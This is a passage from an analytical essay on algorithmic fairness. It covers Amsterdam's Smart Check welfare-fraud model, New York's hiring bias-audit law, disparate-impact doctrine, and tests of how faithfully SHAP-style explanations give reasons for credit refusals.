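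### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that an investigation without good cause harms the person investigated, and that all groups should bear these mistakes equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric put too much weight on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

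The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. Officials need to know only how many people are in the group and how many of those flagged turned out to need no investigation. The false positive rate also requires the true status of everyone the model did not flag, most of whom investigators never examine.

But when groups have equal false positive shares, people who did nothing wrong can still face unequal risks of investigation. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch share in the table to the Dutch level of 13.70%. Only 40.3% of the non-Dutch group needed no investigation, so their false positive rate would be 13.70 / 40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for the Dutch group. With equal shares, the higher a group's base rate, the more likely its blameless members are to be investigated. Someone who thinks that fairness is owed to those people, as ProPublica's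 argument implies, would have chosen the false positive rate instead.

### What reweighting changed

For the pre-pilot, the city ran the original model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did badly on the city's chosen metric, wrongly flagging people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

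The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, much as Singh and colleagues had done. It gave investigation-worthy files more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if they had a non-Western one, and did the opposite for files that had not been investigation-worthy.

A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose 45 of 100 Western files and 60 of 100 non-Western files are labelled investigation-worthy. The developer gives the 45 files a weight of 1.17 each and the 60 files a weight of 0.875, so that each set counts as 52.5 files. The remaining 55 Western and 40 non-Western files get weights of 0.86 and 1.19, so that each set counts as 47.5. Both groups then have the same base rate in the weighted data, and a feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Reweighting removes some of the caseworkers' bias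 if that bias caused the original difference, but it removes a real difference from the weighted data if the groups did differ, and the labels alone can't show which is the case.

The correction worked by the city's metric. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city had not tried to correct other biases, and the bias against men remained.

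The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The rate had already been worse for Dutch applicants in the published example, so a correction in favour of non-Dutch applicants was likely to widen the gap. More informative features or better labels might have prevented this by improving both metrics, but reweighting adds no new information.

The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children, a spokesperson later told the reporters. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in writing that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard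 to detect. The possible combinations of characteristics soon become too numerous for a city to check with a few thousand files.

### The pilot

The city was optimistic by the spring of 2023. In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city claimed in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. From April to August, the city ran Smart Check on real applications.

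Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden, describes the procedure in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* ("Legal protection against risk profiling", 2025). The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. A member of staff then checked each flagged application using a list of six questions, one of them about the three data points that had counted most in the score. The checklist was supposed to stop staff from simply confirming the model's suggestion. Only cases that still looked doubtful went to an enforcement specialist.

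The biases had now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations, and that its flags were about as likely to be justified as those from caseworkers.

The City of Amsterdam assessed the model more positively than the journalists did. Its project overview says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt, who relies on the city's evaluation, likewise reports that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no parallel group of applications for comparison. But the journalists' account fits better with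 their separate finding that the model's threshold was probably too low.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot showing that the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The council agreed to end the work in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

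### Why the results may have changed

The low threshold probably explains the excess of flags. Suppose that half of the training files were investigation-worthy, but only 7% of real applications are. In the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07 / 0.93 to adjust for real applicants gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. The model was supposed to flag likely problems, but it would flag people with only about a 9% chance of having one. (The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged among welfare recipients, so it only roughly indicates the true share among applicants.) Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

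Why the bias reversed is harder to explain. The corrected model had looked balanced on nationality before the pilot, which makes it less likely that reweighting had overcorrected. Reweighting does not easily explain the result on sex either, because the corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often in the earlier tests but women more often in the pilot. If the city deployed the same model it had tested, something other than the model must have changed between the tests and the pilot.

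One possible explanation is that the applicants in the pilot differed from those in the earlier data. The training files covered only cases that the city had chosen to investigate, and the pre-pilot applications were one to two years older than those in the pilot. Reweighting balances the groups in the data developers apply it to, and that balance may disappear under distribution shift, such as a change in the mix of applicants.

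The labels may have changed as well. In the pre-pilot, experts judged the flagged applications without consequences for anyone, while in the pilot, staff used a new checklist and had real applicants waiting. If the pilot reviewers cleared women or Dutch nationals more readily, the model would appear to have wrongly flagged more of them even if its scores had stayed the same. This is speculative, but there is a hint of it in the city's data, which show that caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It is odd that two very different screening methods produced the same pattern of mistakes, and one explanation would be that later reviewers tended to clear the same groups.

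The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose 200 of the 408 flags were mistakes and half of the 1,582 applicants were women. A 22% difference would then mean 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in eight. On these assumptions, the city was right to call its analysis inconclusive, though a pilot of this size could not have shown that the model was fair either.

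### Whether the city should have stopped

The city defended Smart Check largely by pointing to how bad the alternative was. Until 2007 the welfare department visited every applicant's home, and Bodaar said the city wanted to check only people who really needed it. The city had consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

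The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project since March 2022. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using year of birth, and the city responded by removing that and other variables. De Zwart thought the project was wrong in principle because nobody can predict citizens' behavior from past data, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

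Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a broader case against risk profiling in welfare and policing. It argues that governments have no reliable record of who commits benefit fraud, so they train models on stand-ins such as honest mistakes in applications. This objection partly applies to Smart Check. The city said it was looking for incorrect applications, whether or not anyone had lied, but its labels still depended on a caseworker's opinion of what deserved investigation. Amnesty also argues that deleting sensitive characteristics doesn't help much because inequality affects so many ordinary variables, and the pre-pilot results support that. The pilot is weaker evidence for Amnesty's stronger claim, that such systems inevitably target historically marginalised groups, because its bias by nationality was against Dutch applicants.

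Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a position between the two. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, described in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts concludes that fairness metrics can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether the difference is justified. Developers can also satisfy a metric in a vast number of ways, many of which don't serve its purpose. Weerts thinks fraud detection models could be acceptable in some cases, but doubts that they are worth the cost of building and running them properly.

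Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping was that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, replies that nobody ever can, and that the question should be how much bias is acceptable. This criticism is fair, because a demand for certainty would rule out any model, as well as the caseworkers the city's model was meant to replace.

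Unusually, Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers' mistakes with the same metric as the model's. The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, but after reweighting it looked substantially fairer than they did. By ending the project, the city went back to a process that it had itself found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about this, and so was Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, who asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held that view.

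In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam listed its safeguards against bias among caseworkers. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origin. The draft contains no measurements of caseworkers' bias, only a note to its drafters about possibly adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis. The city also promised a separate report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

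## New York's bias audit law: a fairness metric fixed in advance

Amsterdam's officials chose their own fairness metric, but New York City sets the metric for employers by law. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has calculated a metric called the impact ratio within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

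Because the law fixes the metric, employers don't have to argue over which one to use, as ProPublica and Northpointe did. But employers and their auditors still decide which applicants to count and which jobs to combine, and those decisions can change the result as much as a different metric would.

### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). As a law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), explains, a tool counts if the employer does one of three things:

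- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

A manager who treats a tool's score as one consideration among several equal ones is therefore outside the law.

According to the department's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but not software that searches a bank of CVs for people who haven't applied for a specific job. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but needs no official approval. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure that one took place. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the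 tool at least 10 business days before using it.

The law sets no pass mark and "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The department's own job is to check that the audits and notices exist, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's human rights commission.

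### The impact ratio

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool recommends 120 of 400 women (30%) and 200 of 500 men (40%), the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that score applicants rather than select them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

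The usual benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign that can lead to an investigation. New York adopted the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold.

Unlike the error rates in the COMPAS dispute, the impact ratio requires no record of who would have done the job well. This is an advantage because such records are often missing or depend on a manager's opinion. But a tool can have a good ratio without being useful, as the mortgage data showed.

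The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If a tool recommends 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is a high 0.89, although the tool rejects women twice as often as men. If it recommends 3% of men and 2% of women, the ratio is only 0.67, although the rates differ by one percentage point.

### One ratio for many jobs

Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

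| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 (for A) |
| Job 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 (for B) |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. New York's rules let an audit pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and under the department's guidance, they need not have used it to fill the same type of position. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

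The effect also occurs in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applications went through pymetrics, which assesses applicants with short online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The researchers had independent access to the data, and pymetrics could not edit or veto their work.

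They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it met two conditions. The impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference in selection rates had to be statistically significant in a two-sample z-test, which divides the difference by the amount of variation expected from chance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The researchers required z to be at least 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Suppose a model recommends 56% of White and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. With 50 applicants in each group, z is 1.4, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each, z is 4.4, so the researchers would count the position.

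| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

Every racial group had a pooled ratio above 0.8, as pymetrics's researchers had reported earlier, but 136 of the 772 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants.

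The last column corrects for the significant results that hundreds of tests will produce by luck. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. (This is the false discovery rate again, with positions in place of loan applicants.) The correction ranks the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance and sets a stricter standard than 5% for most of them. About 82 positions remain flagged for Black applicants. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of the group's total.

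If the researchers had compared two fixed groups, chance alone would have produced a significant gap against Black applicants in about 2.5% of positions, or 19 of 772. The number expected by chance should be somewhat higher, because they compared each group with the group that did best in that position, and chance affects which group that is. Even so, 136 positions is far more than chance is likely to explain.

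The main weakness in the evidence is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing data, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect their results to understate total adverse impact. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the estimated share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. The study also applies an American standard to a partly international pool. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

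The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they can't say whether the employers broke the law. They also don't know how employers used the recommendations, although they believe a negative recommendation very likely led to rejection. The data end before New York began enforcing its law, and other vendors' tools may behave differently.

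Pymetrics tried to prevent this outcome by removing bias from each model. Outside researchers, in a study pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation for the outcome is that the real applicants differed from the people in the training data, as may have happened in Amsterdam, but the study doesn't test this.

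Bommasani and colleagues conclude that auditors should measure adverse impact for each position, as employers already should under federal guidelines. They are right that pooling positions can hide large gaps, but a small employer may have too few applicants per position for a meaningful test. A slight disadvantage that recurs in every job may also show up only in the pooled data. Publishing both the per-position and pooled figures would make sense.

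Even a separate ratio for every position would not show how often the same people are rejected everywhere. In the study, about 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applications, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3%. Rejection from all four could be equally common in every racial group and so leave the impact ratios unchanged. Some of the excess may reflect applicants who were a poor fit for all four jobs. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, but its designers had made the CVs equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants to reject everywhere.

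### A whole hiring process in Barcelona

New York's audits examine the tool, not the whole process that applicants go through. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits such a process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches registered job seekers with employers. Staff turn each vacancy into search terms, enter them in a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

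Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The rates at which staff shortlisted candidates look different once the auditor separates the vacancies by salary or by contract:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
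| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The two ratios below 0.8 are for mid-salary jobs and full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that the gap for full-time work can't reflect women's preferences, because staff, not candidates, decide who is matched with which vacancy. This argument isn't conclusive, because staff may take account of preferences that candidates have stated. The data contain nothing about skills or experience, and 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The audit therefore can't separate the effects of the software, the staff and the pool of candidates.

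The contrast between equal totals and unequal parts is also a little weaker than it looks, because part of it comes from comparing different stages rather than from separating the jobs. The equal total is for hiring, while the unequal figures for individual jobs are for shortlisting, an earlier stage. Shortlisting was also unequal overall, at least at first, with a gap between men and women of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017.

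Galdón-Clavell says that a compliance audit like New York's would have found the Barcelona system non-discriminatory. But New York's law might not have required an audit at all. Staff themselves reviewed the profiles, and the candidates had registered with an agency rather than applied for a specific job, so the system resembles the CV-bank searches that the law doesn't cover.

### How the choice of data can change an audit

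An employer that wants a better ratio can try to find data that produces one instead of finding a better tool. New York's rules give employers several choices that make this possible, though an employer could also make those choices in good faith.

Pooling data across employers has the most powerful effect on the ratio. Suppose an employer's tool selects 30% of 500 women and 50% of 500 men, a ratio of 0.6. Among the vendor's other clients, the tool selects 48% of 9,500 women and 50% of 9,500 men. The combined rates are 47.1% and 50%, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.94 without changing any decisions.

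The choice of period matters too. The law does not specify which past data to use, although the department says an audit should explain any restriction to a region or period. In Barcelona, staff shortlisted about 18% of candidates in 2017 and about 9% in 2022, while the gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points. If there were equal numbers of men and women, those figures imply a ratio of about 0.69 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022.

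Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 100,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 1,999 people, more than enough for a reliable test. Auditors must not infer an applicant's race or sex, so anyone who doesn't state theirs goes into an "unknown" category. If too few people remain, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements.

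The published summary must identify the data and give the number of unknowns, so a careful reader could spot some of these choices. But a summary of pooled data doesn't have to show each employer's ratio, and the reader can't work it out from the total.

### Whether employers and the city complied

Few employers seem to have published an audit. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers, and according to Galdón-Clavell, only 5% had posted an audit and 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Five per cent of 391 is about 20 employers, so the 96% may count individual ratios rather than audits. Employers with bad results may have dropped the tool or kept quiet, so the high ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

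The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer that posts no audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders can't tell which. Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said that many employers decide the law doesn't cover their tool because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), which quotes Fichter, notes that the city's original proposal would have covered most automated tools. The final rule gives employers a reason to describe human review as decisive even if it isn't.

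The city's own checking was also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that department staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. These were possible breaches of the city's requirements, not findings of biased hiring. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which suggests the problem was partly procedural.

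The department had also relied on complaints to find violations. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. Relying on complaints would be a weak approach even with a working helpline, because the department asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports. The department promised staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

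### The dispute over unequal outcomes

The four-fifths rule belongs to a branch of US law whose future is uncertain. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers neutral-looking practices that exclude one group more than another and are unrelated to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress added this doctrine, known as disparate impact, to the statute in 1991.

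In a disparate-impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes a smaller disparity.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it allows liability for unequal outcomes without regard to the employer's likely intent. According to the opinion, nearly every hiring criterion disadvantages some group, so an employer that could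 be liable for any disparity has a reason to make decisions by race to even out the results. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government can't pressure employers into doing it. The opinion's main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to either accept the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better and risk a lawsuit, or discard the results because of race.

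The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three limits. Employers would only have to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests would count as job-related unless proven otherwise. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. They would also have to prove that an alternative works equally well, taking cost into account, and would lose if its equivalence was reasonably debatable.

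That last requirement would be especially hard to meet for a hiring algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues had data on millions of applications, far more than a rejected applicant would usually have, and still couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost.

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarises it. The officials argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since the 1964 text also covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined, and that the opinion offers no evidence that employers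 make race-based decisions under this pressure. They describe the existing rules as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated hiring systems.

The critics have the stronger case on the text of the statute, since Congress wrote disparate impact into it. The pymetrics case gives some support to the government lawyers' argument about pressure to consider race, because the company took group outcomes into account when it built its models and regarded the EEOC's standard as the relevant one. That doesn't establish that it discriminated. An employer that drops a game because it predicts nothing about the job has treated nobody unfairly, even if a bad impact ratio prompted the check. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.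 The impact ratio can't show this, but a low ratio is a reason to check.

The opinion doesn't change the law. Husch Blackwell notes that it can't amend Title VII or bind federal courts, that workers can still sue, and that states and cities can enforce their own rules. Its practical effect is on federal agencies, and it directly criticizes the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its main objection to them concerns the detailed studies employers must do to justify a test with adverse impact. One type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

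Federal agencies have since begun to abandon the guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations on 31 July 2026, with limited effect on private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC's agenda listed a final rule for November that would rescind its own version from January 2027, National Law Review reports, but the EEOC said that this would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. (The guidance that the EEOC rescinded on 30 June was a different set, on affirmative action.) The law firm Ogletree stresses that such an agenda states only what an agency intends to do. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has now gone to the White House for review. Local Law 144 is a city law with its own rules for calculating the impact ratio,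 so New York employers would still have to publish the ratio after a federal rescission, even if the EEOC no longer treated 0.8 as a warning sign.

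## Reasons for refusing credit: competing tests of a true explanation

New York employers publish one ratio for many applicants, so a rejected applicant can't learn anything about their own case from it. American lenders, by contrast, have had to tell each applicant they refuse the principal reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind this duty. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that applicants could improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records.

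The official interpretation of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender can't just tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score. Listing the key factors behind a credit score isn't enough either, according to a CFPB notice in the Federal Register.

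In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that this duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. In a second circular a year later, it warned lenders using AI that in many cases they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, and in April 2026 it removed the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, from Regulation B. But as Shanklin and colleagues note, the statute, the notice requirement and the official interpretation are still in place. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give accurate reasons, but now has less official advice on how to find them.

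### From a complex model to a list of reasons

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each answer on the form, so the reasons for a refusal are easy to find. Among other methods, the official interpretation allows the lender to name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants.

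A complex model has no separate points to compare, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Feature attribution tries to produce such points after the fact. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In outline, it works like this:

1. Start from a reference, such as an approved applicant or the average of past applicants.
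2. Switch the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the model's score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average the changes for each input.

The averages always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. (With many inputs there are far too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample or uses a shortcut.)

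A made-up model adds 0.6 to an applicant's refusal score if they have a recent missed payment (a), an old default (b) or both, and adds 0.3 if their credit cards are close to the limit (c). An applicant with all three scores 0.9, and a reference applicant with none scores 0. The missed payment adds 0.6 when it is switched before the default and nothing when it is switched after, so its average is 0.3. The same is true of the default. The card balance always adds 0.3. SHAP therefore gives all three factors the same score, and a lender can't use it to name the most important one.

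The result also depends on choices that users rarely see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none of them is free of assumptions. One choice is the reference applicant with whom the refused applicant is compared. Suppose that each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to a refusal score and each ten percentage points of card use adds 0.3. The refused applicant has 2 years of history and uses 60% of their limit. Compared with a borderline approved applicant who has 3 years and uses 30%, history accounts for 0.2 of the difference in score and card use for 0.9. Compared with a very strong applicant who has 15 years and uses 20%, history accounts for 2.6 and card use for 1.2. The principal reason for refusal changes from card use to credit history, although the model and the refused applicant are the same.

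Another choice is what to substitute for an input treated as absent. One version of SHAP uses values from other people, which can create an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Another uses values that are likely given the rest of the application. If two inputs always move together and the model uses only one of them, this second version divides that input's influence equally between the two. The notice could then name a factor the model never used, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to describe factors "actually considered or scored". Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which income, age and credit history are not.

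### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, whether or not it is faithful. A notice that gives "insufficient income" as the reason for refusal would seem plausible to most people, even if the model had relied mainly on the applicant's postcode. A notice that cites the brand of the applicant's phone would seem absurd, but if the model had used it, the applicant and the regulator would both want to know.

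Asking people which explanation they find better therefore mostly measures plausibility. This matters because credit notices are meant partly to prevent discrimination, and a lender that refused someone because of a protected characteristic could hide it behind a believable, harmless reason. To check faithfulness, someone has to test the explanation against the model, usually by changing the inputs and seeing how the score responds.

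### Three metrics and one refused applicant

Researchers have proposed many such tests. Three of the best known are below. In the notation used here, s is the model's score for the outcome being explained (in this case, refusal), x is the applicant's data and R is the set of factors in the explanation.

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). A low value is better, because it means that the named factors alone produce almost the whole score.
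- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). A high value is better, because it means that the score drops without the named factors.
- Infidelity = the average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes I. Here φ is the list of scores that the explanation gives to the inputs, and φ · I is the change in the model's score that it predicts. A low value is better.

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced the first two in 2020 for models that classify text, where removing a factor means deleting words. Suppose the lender in the example above can give only one reason.

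| Reason named | Score with only this factor | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this factor | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: missed payment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| b: old default | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| c: card balance | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The missed payment is a better reason than the card balance when judged by sufficiency, because it produces two thirds of the score on its own. It is worthless when judged by comprehensiveness, because the old default would have had the same effect without it, and the card balance is then the best reason. The old default does exactly as well as the missed payment on both metrics.

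Which answer is more useful depends partly on the lender's cut-off, which neither metric uses. If the lender refuses everybody above 0.5, the missed payment alone would have led to a refusal, and paying down the cards would not have prevented it. If the cut-off is 0.7, the missed payment alone would not have led to a refusal, and paying down the cards would have brought the applicant below the cut-off.

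Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on which factors the evaluator chooses to remove. SHAP gives the three factors scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. A simpler explanation gives each factor the drop in the model's score when that factor alone is removed, which is 0, 0 and 0.3. If the evaluator removes one factor at a time, the simpler explanation has a perfect infidelity of 0, and SHAP has 0.06. If the evaluator removes two at a time, SHAP still has 0.06, but the simpler explanation has 0.12, because it predicts no change when both the missed payment and the default are removed.

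This disagreement comes from the "or" in the model's rule. In a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, as Amsterdam's welfare model did, the factor that raises the score most on its own is also the one whose removal lowers it most. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness then agree on the best single reason, once the lender has fixed a reference. That is a good argument for using such models in lending, if they predict well enough. A longer notice can also help. In this example the lender could list all three factors, but a real model may have dozens of inputs, and a notice has room for about four reasons.

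### What a test of faithfulness leaves open

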